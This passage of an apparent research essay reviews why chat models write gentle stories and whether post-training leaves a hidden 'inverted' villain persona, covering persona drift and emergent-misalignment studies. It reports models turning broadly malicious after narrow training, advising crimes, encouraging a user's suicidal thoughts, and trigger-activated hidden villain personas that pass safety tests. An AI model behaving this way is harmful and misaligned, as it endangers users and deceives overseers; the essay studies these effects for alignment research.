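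0.24³ / (0.24³ + 0.76³) ≈ 3%

Those were the shares of unhappy arcs in Tian and colleagues' films and in GPT-4's plots. The match shows that raters with no objection to unhappy endings could cause a shortage of that size, but it doesn't establish the real value of γ.

The formula applies to individual texts, though, not to kinds of ending. If a model could write 76 different happy stories and 24 unhappy ones, each with a probability of 1%, raising γ would not change the share of unhappy endings. The bias removes dark endings only if each dark story is less predictable than each happy one. That is plausible for a betrayal, which must go against what the reader expects, but less so for a steady decline, which GPT-4 also avoided.

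Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence of a bias in helpfulness ratings, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and the test was not specific to stories. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the test used the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

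Typicality bias explains sameness better than it explains the missing conflict. When Olmo 3 went through DPO, its continuations of *New Yorker* stories became more neutral, and neutral sentences were already the most common kind. That fits. But surprise and curiosity, the next most common group, fell by half, while warmth, which was much rarer, increased slightly. A general preference for the typical should have done roughly the opposite to those two. (This is only a rough check, since the formula concerns whole stories and the figures count sentences.)

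A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, found that stories converged on the same emotional arcs even when the training method was designed to preserve variety. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that amplified preferences hidden in the data. A hidden preference for recovery and reconciliation would reduce dark endings even if they were common in the base model's stories.

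Some of the predictability in models' writing exists before post-training. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared how well a language model could predict text by models and text by professional writers. For a small Gemma 3 model, the ratio between the two was 2.21 before instruction tuning and 3.90 afterwards. The paper calls post-training the main amplifier of the gap, but not its only cause.

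### Whether people prefer gentle stories

If chat models write gentle stories because people like them, we might expect ordinary people to write gentle stories too. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compares stories that people and chat models wrote from the same prompts. In 2019, 250 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, continued a story about a human who creates an artificial human. In half the prompts the creator falls in love with the creation, and in the other half somebody else does. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 stories from these prompts.

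Only the human stories dealt with loneliness, violence, obsession, or replacing a dead person with an artificial one. In one, David dresses his creation in the clothes of Amy, whom he lost in a fire, though he knows the creation isn't Amy. In another, a creator falsely tells his creation that she has brain damage and that they were in love before her accident. GPT's stories mostly presented love between humans and machines as a sign of social progress and ended with a moral, such as "love knows no boundaries".

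The crowdworkers evidently didn't share the models' habits when they wrote, but dark themes were still uncommon in their stories. Grief appeared in 11 of the 250 stories and loneliness in 25. At the same rates, GPT's 80 stories would have included only three or four about grief and eight about loneliness. A process that exaggerated the most typical human stories could have removed both themes.

The topic may also have affected the result, because a developer has reasons to discourage an AI model from writing about machines that ruin people's lives. The crowdworkers were also writing stories, while the people who shape a chat model rate its answers, and someone who would write about a dead wife might still rate a cheerful story higher when it comes from an assistant. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that chat models tend to produce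 writing that is pleasant rather than original, as such ratings would encourage. Beguš's comparison can't confirm that raters behave this way.

The raters may be models instead of people. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) say it is common to have one model write two stories and another choose the better one. They tested automatic judges on 1,133 sets of four stories in which people had verified the best one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four of the eight existing reward models did worse, and the best judge of any kind, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time.

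The reward models tended to score stories by language models higher than human ones, and they were generally better at recognising fluency than other qualities. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to write more like other chat models, even if human readers wanted something else. In this test, four language models usually chose the best story by vote before people checked it, so the benchmark may itself be biased towards stories that language models rate highly.

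### The lighthouse keeper

Familiarity can't explain why so many chat models write about lighthouse keepers called Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote 20,000 stories in response to five bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

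These words are rare in published novels and in the fiction Olmo 3 was trained on before post-training. The table gives their frequency per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training | Fiction in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

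Olmo's post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 of them had any of the 11 words. That share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning answer.

Most of the other stories were nothing like these. Three-quarters of the total came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it. Many were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and stories on several topics often included crude humour or adult content. Olmo still wrote about Elias, even though its post-training data included plenty of this rowdier fiction.

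Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few examples can have a disproportionate influence. Nobody retrained the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared, so *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) overstates their work when it describes it as tracing the pattern end to end to its source. The evidence is also better for the names than for the setting. "Elara" is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pre-training fiction, but "lighthouse" is only about twice as common and "keeper" is slightly rarer.

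The apparent disproportion may have a simpler explanation. Someone who asks for fan fiction gets the characters they asked for, so a model learns little from those stories about what to write when the user names nobody. The model's stories should instead be compared with the training stories that answered equally bare requests. If Elias is common in those, the model is simply imitating those examples. Hamilton and Mimno report that more complex prompts gave similar results, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

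They didn't count villains, but the default story they found has little room for one. Its hero often works alone, and the usual jobs (clockmaker, baker, librarian) suggest a peaceful village. If a few thousand example stories set this default, villains may be scarce in response to bare prompts only because of which stories were used. A different set might have made murderers as common as clockmakers.

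Hamilton and Mimno also suggest, as a question for later research, that training may steer models towards the stories that are safest for work and away from copyrighted characters. If so, models would learn their default kind of story from the example stories, and safety training would lead them to choose it. Avoiding copyrighted characters might also remove villains, since fan fiction often borrows villains as well as heroes.

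### Weak plotting

A villain who hides his intentions is hard to write because the author has to keep track of who knows what. A model that can't do this might write a lonely hero and a quiet resolution instead. If this explanation is right, villains should become more common with better planning and more capable models, and base models should have at least as much trouble writing them as chat models do.

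The explanation has some support, because GPT-4 was poor at locating turning points and its stories became more suspenseful when it planned them. *Fabula*, a planning tool, makes a model state each important character's objective in a scene, what is at stake and what stands in the way. It also contrasts how characters present themselves with what they are hiding, which is much of what a concealed villain requires. Writers who tried it praised the structure and the scenes, but several found the writing "generic" or "corny", so competent structure evidently didn't make the results surprising.

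*StoryBox* (2025) simulates characters in a shared world and turns the events into a story. A test of the system suggests that the characters' default behaviour matters as well. The system occasionally makes characters do something abnormal at random, and removing this feature lowered scores more than removing any other component, particularly for creativity, character development and the quality of conflict. Random misbehaviour requires no understanding of plot, so part of the problem was probably that the characters were too well behaved.

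*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models of different sizes write stories that began "Once upon a time". The larger chat models generally wrote less varied stories, even though larger models should understand plots better. Weak plotting may explain clumsy villains, but it doesn't explain well why post-training makes conflict rarer.

### What happened when researchers changed the training

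Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues trained models on human stories and human votes, which tests whether preference training inherently removes dark plots. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), they started from base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and used stories from a Reddit writing forum for both SFT and DPO. In each DPO pair, they treated the story with more votes as the better one.

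They also tried a version of DPO that favours unusual winners. For each pair, the training minimises

loss = −δ log σ(β [ℓ(better) − ℓ(worse)])

where ℓ is the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes a story than it did after SFT, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Ordinary DPO has no δ. Here, δ measures how far the winning story differs from the other stories written for the same prompt. The least unusual story gets a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1, so the model learns most from good stories that few other people would have written.

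The best version's stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human stories. In blind comparisons with GPT-4o, five of the researchers read summaries of the stories. They chose this version's set as more varied every time, and as containing the best story 68% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o's.

Chung and colleagues measured variety and quality, not darkness, but their published examples suggest a difference in darkness too. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt or fear of failure, and in two of them a loved one offered reassurance. Llama, trained with ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories, wrote a story in which a king murders his wife because of a prophecy while their son watches. When trained with the version of DPO that favoured unusual stories, it wrote about a couple with dark secrets and a family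 that hunts sea spirits.

The model that wrote the murder was trained with ordinary DPO, without a reward for variety. One prompt is very little evidence, but it shows that DPO can leave dark plots intact when the preferred stories include them. This result doesn't separate the effects of safety training from those of raters' tastes, because the Reddit data replaced both the safety examples and the usual judges.

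A later experiment produced stories darker than human ones. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) started from the chat version of the same Llama model, trained it on 25,000 popular Reddit stories and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a small Gemini model preferred its story to a human one. They class this as RLVR, but rewarding a judge's preference is closer to preference training. By the end, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% of the model's stories were overwritten.

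This is strong evidence against any claim that training on judgments always makes fiction gentler. The starting model had already been through its developer's post-training, which didn't prevent the change. The judge's preferences may have caused it, since Gemini also gave most of its own stories bleak settings in *StoryScope*. However, a story can have an ominous tone without a villain.

Damani and colleagues then added human demonstrations. A second model learned to distinguish human stories from the trained model's, using short descriptions of plot, style and tone. The reward now depended on both winning the comparison and passing as human. This brought variety and tone back towards human levels and made the stories less dark.

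Two other interventions aim to increase variety, which could happen without any increase in villains. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) builds preference pairs partly from a base model's answers, which a chat model rewrites and a filter screens for safety. The method recovers a wider range of answers, but the filter might remove some dark material along with the harmful material. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) gives a base model further training on creative writing before reinforcement learning.

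Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it chose the best story 75% of the time. In about 30,000 pairs, the winner was a human story and the loser was a model's rewrite of it, sometimes with only the ending changed. Such pairs should teach a reward model to accept unhappy endings where human authors wrote them. But the benchmark's five criteria (coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance) don't include dark content, so we can't tell from the scores whether this happened.

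Training on literary authors is another promising route. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tested ChatGPT before and after extra training on one author's complete works. Readers with advanced writing degrees preferred human experts' passages before the training. Afterwards they preferred the model's, with odds of 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style and 1.87 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. The paper attributes the reversal to the loss of clichés and other signs of AI writing. A model trained on a crime novelist might write murderers better, but these results concern only style and quality.

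### The missing experiment on safety data

No published study seems to have changed only the safety examples in a model's training and then measured villains in its stories. Such a study would be feasible, because developers already make models without safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a version of GPT-4o whose post-training data had no safety-related requests or refusals. Its developers then trained it to answer every request. Researchers with access to this model could compare its stories with those of the standard GPT-4o, though the added compliance training would make any difference harder to interpret.

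Olmo 3 would allow a cleaner test, since its training data are public. Researchers could repeat its post-training several times from the same base model and change one thing each time.

| Change | Explanation tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace safety examples with an equal number of harmless ones | Safety training | More villains, and better performances of them |
| Adjust preference pairs so that the more typical answer no longer wins more often | Taste for familiar text | More rare plots of every kind, including betrayals |
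| Remove the 3,053 stories that contain the 11 words | Influential examples | Elias disappears, and the share of villains changes |
| Apply the same post-training to a larger base model | Weak plotting | More villains who conceal their plans successfully |

Each version would write stories from bare prompts, and readers would measure the villain share, the pairing rate and the turn rate. Each would also play assigned villains, and people would judge the results. The role-play should include difficult characters who are not wicked, such as loyal ones, because a model that improved at those too would have improved at role-play in general.

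Even this design could miss an effect of safety training. Other chat models with safety training of their own wrote many of Olmo's example answers, and Olmo could learn their caution from ordinary stories and advice that no safety filter would catch. If Olmo wrote more villains when trained without the safety examples, that would be strong evidence for the safety explanation, but if nothing changed, the explanation could still be right.

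## What the evidence says about inverted personas

We can ask what the scarcity of villains means for Nardo's argument without knowing which training examples caused it. The claim that "a model trained to be good has an evil counterpart" could mean three quite different things, and it is easy to worry about the most alarming one after arguing only for the mildest.

### Drift, elicitation and presence

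The drift claim is Nardo's conjecture that a long enough conversation will turn a chat model into a villain without anyone asking it to. If this drift applies to the characters models write in general, trustworthy characters in their stories should often become villains, and more often in longer stories.

The elicitation claim, which is the Waluigi effect itself, is that the opposite persona should be easier to bring out after the training than before. A chat model that plays a villain well on request doesn't confirm this unless it did so less readily or less well before the training.

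The presence claim is only that a model still represents villains after post-training. If that is true, a request or a small intervention should be able to produce a recognisable villain, but we can infer almost nothing about what the model writes by default.

| Claim | Prediction for fiction | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Good characters often turn bad unasked | Few ruinous plots from GPT-4, slightly fewer recasting twists than in human stories |
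| Elicitation | Requested villains improve with training | Olmo 3 played immoral characters about half as well after DPO |
| Presence | A small intervention brings villains back | Amplifying a character's immoral traits raised fidelity |

The fiction evidence counts most against the drift claim, but only indirectly. No study seems to have counted how often good characters turn bad in chat models' stories or base models' continuations.

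If the elicitation claim were right, DPO should have improved Olmo's villains, but it made them worse. This is the only evidence from fiction that comes close to testing the claim, though the comparison started after SFT and a film villain is not the exact opposite of a helpful assistant. In the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a reader proposed a better test, in which Nardo would register predictions and then blind-test base and trained versions of several models. Another confound discussed in the comments is that more capable models are better at following strange prompts, so new jailbreaks may reflect growing ability more than any side effect of training for good behaviour.

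Fiction does no damage to the presence claim, and the experiment that amplified immoral traits supports it.

### A hidden villain with invented numbers

Suppose a conversation begins with a 10% chance that the character speaking is a hidden villain and a 90% chance that he is good. The good character never misbehaves. The villain has a 5% chance of giving himself away on each turn, and otherwise talks exactly like the good character.

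The chance that a villain stays hidden for 20 turns is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of a reveal in that time is therefore

0.10 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 6.4%

and if there has been no reveal, the villain's share has fallen to

(0.10 × 0.95²⁰) / (0.10 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.90) ≈ 3.8%

Nardo was right that a single polite line barely raises the probability that the character is a hero, but twenty of them cut the chance of a reveal on the next turn from 0.5% to 0.19%. The total risk of a reveal can't exceed 10%, however long the conversation lasts, because only a villain can reveal himself and the character had only a 10% chance of being one at the start. A reader made the same point to Nardo using a villain who misbehaves half the time, so that each good line doubles the odds that the character is a hero.

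With fixed characters, the risk can never exceed the starting share, so if post-training cuts that share from 10% to 1%, the risk is at most 1%.

Nardo accepted the arithmetic but replied that training would already have removed villains who slip at random, leaving only those who wait for a particular phrase. This is plausible, since in the example 100 turns without a slip reduce the villain's share to less than 0.1%. But a villain who waits for a trigger behaves perfectly in ordinary conversation, so the reply replaces the claim that the model drifts toward the villain with the claim that the villain is present.

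Nardo also thought RLHF might make things worse. One reader objected that training reinforces only the behavior that appears during training, so a villain who gives the same answers as the hero doesn't become more likely relative to the hero. On this view, RLHF reduces the number of careless villains and leaves perfectly hidden ones as common as before.

### How the bound fails

The 10% bound holds only if the model remembers the whole conversation. If it remembers only the last 20 turns, the villain's share never falls below 3.8%. Each further turn then has a 0.19% chance of a reveal, and the total chance over 1,000 turns is about 86%. Several readers defended Nardo's conclusion for this reason. Current chat models remember far more than 20 turns, so this would matter only in extremely long conversations.

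The problem is more serious if good characters can turn bad. Suppose each good character has a 0.1% chance per turn of becoming openly villainous, as Walter White does in *Breaking Bad*. The table shows the chance that a villain has appeared.

| Turns | Fixed characters, 10% villains | Fixed characters, 1% villains | Good can turn, 10% villains | Good can turn, 1% villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
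| 20 | 6.4% | 0.6% | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 26.3% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% |

If characters never change, cutting the share that start out bad to a tenth cuts the risk to a tenth, however long the conversation. If good characters can become bad, the same cut removes about two-thirds of the risk over 20 turns but hardly any over 1,000. Post-training would then have to make good characters less likely to become bad, which is a different task from choosing a good character at the start.

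Villains can also reform, and readers pointed Nardo to the many plots in which a villain changes sides or a brainwashed character recovers. If good characters become bad at a rate a per turn and bad ones reform at a rate b, the share who are bad settles at a / (a + b). With a at 0.1% and b at 1%, that is about 9%. A conversation will end with the villain and stay there only if b is close to zero.

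### What happens in long conversations

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured something close to drift in three open-weight chat models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3). They had each model answer the same questions in up to 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and demon, and recorded its activations (the numbers inside the network as it writes). The activations for different roles varied mainly along one direction, with consultants and reviewers at one end, bards and ghosts at the other, and the default assistant close to the consultants. The researchers could then track a model's position on this "Assistant Axis" during a conversation.

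Other chat models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

So Nardo was right that a model can leave its trained persona without anyone trying to make it. The rest of the drift claim fits the evidence less well, because the Llama conversation, though dangerous, doesn't resemble a hidden enemy revealing himself. Lu and colleagues also mention models that reinforced delusions or supported a user's isolation, which an overly agreeable companion might do without malice.

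The models' movements don't look much like an attractor either. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on that message than on where it was before. A model in an attractor state should stay put whatever the user writes next. (The user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so this isn't a clean test, and 15 turns may be too few for the slow kind of drift.)

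### The author and the assistant

Even if someone had counted every villain in a chat model's fiction, that fiction would be poor evidence about the model's conduct. Marks and colleagues treat the model as something like an author and the assistant as one of its characters. Novelists who write convincing murderers are no more dangerous in person than novelists who write badly.

Marks and colleagues argue by analogy that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. They apply this to a training method called inoculation prompting. A model trained to write insecure code for users who wanted ordinary code became broadly malicious, but nearly the same training had no such effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Evidently, what a model learns about the assistant from bad behavior depends on whether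 the prompt requested it. In principle, a developer could therefore train a chat model to write excellent villains without making the assistant any worse.

The separation isn't complete, because the assistant's preferences seem to affect other text the model writes, as in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment. Gentle stories are therefore some evidence that the assistant persona was in control during the writing, but little evidence of how firmly it is in control elsewhere. Writing was one of the settings in which Lu and colleagues' models stayed closest to the assistant persona, so tests based on fiction may be the least likely to detect drift. Even in writing, requests for a particular voice tended to move the models away from that persona.

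A model that portrays villains clumsily can still produce villainy. The low villain scores in Moral RolePlay came largely from characters who shouted when they should have schemed, and dangerous advice doesn't require subtlety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study by OpenAI, describes a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A user might follow this advice even though a villain who gave it would be too crude for a novel.

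Playing a role can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) found that models behaved more safely when playing benign characters and complied with more harmful requests when playing malicious ones.

### Narrow training, broad malice

The best evidence for a readily available evil persona comes from training experiments. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many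 other kinds of harmful behaviour.

OpenAI's study reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly malicious, and training on correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but not until 75% of the code examples were bad.

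The researchers then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the features that had become more active after the bad training and tested each by adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the badly trained versions behave better. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

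Several of the other top features also involved fiction, including one for sarcasm in fan fiction and one for conflict in fiction. This supports part of Nardo's account. Models seem to have learned bad characters partly from stories, and bad training seems to use what they learned.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on a villain's answers. GPT-5, told to be an evil assistant who wants to cause suffering, wrote 6,000 replies in each of three fields. A comparison set contained advice that was wrong but not malicious. The models trained on the evil answers became malicious in other fields too, while their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The models trained on wrong advice scored near zero for malice and did worse on the knowledge test.

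This is weaker evidence for a pre-existing malicious persona than the insecure-code result is. Every one of Su and colleagues' evil answers was openly malicious, so a model could learn malice from them without being predisposed to it. The near-zero result for wrong advice also fits poorly with a pre-existing persona, because the same kind of data had made GPT-4o broadly malicious.

The frequency of the effect depends heavily on the model and the measure. OpenAI's study cites an experiment in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually prevented it with little loss of performance on the task being learned. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with the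 original eight questions. The average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00 after training on insecure code and 0.18 after training on bad financial advice.

The newest models in that comparison changed least. Domingues and colleagues measured each change as a fraction of the room left for things to get worse,

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are the rates of bad behaviour before and after the training. Averaged over eight kinds of behaviour, Δ was 0.57 for Ministral 3, 0.08 for Gemma 4 and 0.001 for Qwen3.8. Newer models may be more robust, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the training method left much of its network untouched. Gemma's low average also hides a large rise in deception (0.43).

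### An inverted persona or a stock villain

A stock villain would be a bad character that the model learned from its training text. Unlike an inverted persona, it would not depend on what the assistant was like. Both would suggest robbing a bank, so a list of shocking answers is not enough to tell them apart.

Subtracting assistant features from an ordinary model had only a limited ability to make it malicious, according to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that a villain is the assistant with its traits reversed, though the experiment only approximates a test of it. The researchers looked for features that training on bad advice had made less active, and found several for giving explanations and advice. One was most active where the assistant begins to speak, and adding it back to the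 badly trained models cut their misalignment to below 1%. Subtracting the main assistant feature made the ordinary model's answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

Lu and colleagues' models behaved similarly. Pushing them far away from the assistant end of the axis often produced mystical, theatrical prose, and the roles at the far end included the bard, the hermit and the ghost. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. In these models, the opposite of a helpful assistant seems to be a poet. (The axis runs from the assistant to the average of all the other roles, so its far end was never likely to be purely evil. OpenAI's result doesn't have this problem.)

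Nardo's elicitation claim also predicts that a model with more training in good behaviour is easier to make malicious. OpenAI's study included versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training. Training on bad advice made GPT-4o about equally malicious with or without safety training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially worse than the standard one. The o3-mini result is the opposite of what the claim predicts, although even the versions without safety training had learned to be helpful, so they had some good traits to invert.

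*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained four models on different text before post-training, and one of them got extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and none was consistently more resistant than the rest. The extra material didn't create a stronger inverted persona, but it didn't protect the model either. This counts against the idea that good role models in the training text make the assistant harder to corrupt.

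Bad training also doesn't always produce the same persona. In OpenAI's study, models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. They should have differed less if bad training gave every model the same inverted version of the assistant's persona.

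Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the average of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the trained models' answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training. Recasting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice as computer code, reduced the effect by about half on average.

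They also extracted a direction for misalignment from each trained model. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, but the one from insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

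The evidence about directions is strong. The distance result is good evidence that the effect depends on the data, but the correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable single answers are, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from each network's best layer. Their comparison with a persona is weaker evidence. When they told ordinary models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, which they take to show that a real change of persona looks different. But the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, the latter as strong as the −0.65 that training produced. A persona could also appear more readily in situations that resemble the ones where the model learned it, as people's bad habits do.

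Most likely, models have learned several stock bad characters, and training on bad examples brings out whichever one fits those examples best. One of the features OpenAI identified comes close to an inverted persona. It was most active on sarcastic "what not to do" advice, which reverses common sense point by point. But such jokes are common online, and a model could learn them without ever being trained as an assistant.

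### Suppressed or merely unused

Defenders of Nardo's argument can reply that villainous personas may be suppressed without being erased, and that emergent misalignment shows how little fine-tuning it takes to bring them out.

Proponents of the inverted-persona idea have some good evidence. In OpenAI's mixing experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. A model can therefore change internally before its answers show it. The reinforcement learning result also supports the idea, because rewards alone were enough to produce broad malice. A reward indicates only how good or bad an answer was, which is far less information than a written example contains. OpenAI's researchers infer that such malice is "easy to specify" and may already be represented in the model, much as Nardo argued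 that a villain takes few extra bits to describe.

Su and colleagues showed that a villain persona can also stay hidden. They trained models to answer maliciously after a particular cue and normally otherwise. Without the cue, these models refused at least 95% of harmful requests, so they would probably have passed an ordinary safety test. Because the researchers trained the persona in deliberately, their experiment doesn't show that ordinary post-training leaves a hidden villain in a chat model.

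Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers through Gemma's base model and found nearly the same main directions of variation between characters as in the chat model. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona. This supports the presence claim for characters in general, including the bard and the ghost, and not specifically for villains such as the demon.

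Critics can answer that any model able to follow a crime novel must represent criminals. Calling those criminals suppressed also implies that they would appear if training weren't holding them back. And if many villains would be taken as evidence of a pull towards evil, and few villains as evidence that training has hidden it, then no story a model writes could count as evidence against that pull.

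The hypothesis that post-training suppresses a villain persona would be weaker if base models seldom made good characters turn bad, because post-training would then have had little to suppress. It would also be weaker if harmless personas spread from narrow training as easily as evil ones, because the villain would then have no special status. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as though it were living in the nineteenth century. Nobody concludes from this that chat models have a suppressed nineteenth-century persona. In Su and colleagues' experiments, models trained to flatter or to make things up showed those traits more strongly than models trained to be evil showed evil, whereas the hypothesis would predict the opposite.

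If chat models suppress a villainous persona, removing whatever suppresses it should make them malicious. The follow-up from OpenAI describes the assistant features as protective, which sounds like suppression, but subtracting them from an ordinary model mostly failed to make it malicious. This is probably the most direct evidence against a suppressed villain. It isn't decisive, because the researchers subtracted one feature at a time at a fixed strength, in a single model, and other safeguards could have kept the model from becoming malicious.

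OpenAI's study found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored a model that 6,000 insecure examples had corrupted, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. If the villain were the model's natural state, good behaviour should have been harder to restore than to destroy. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery and traced it largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, its models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. That fits better with a model taking on whichever character its latest training examples suggest than with one having an underlying true self.
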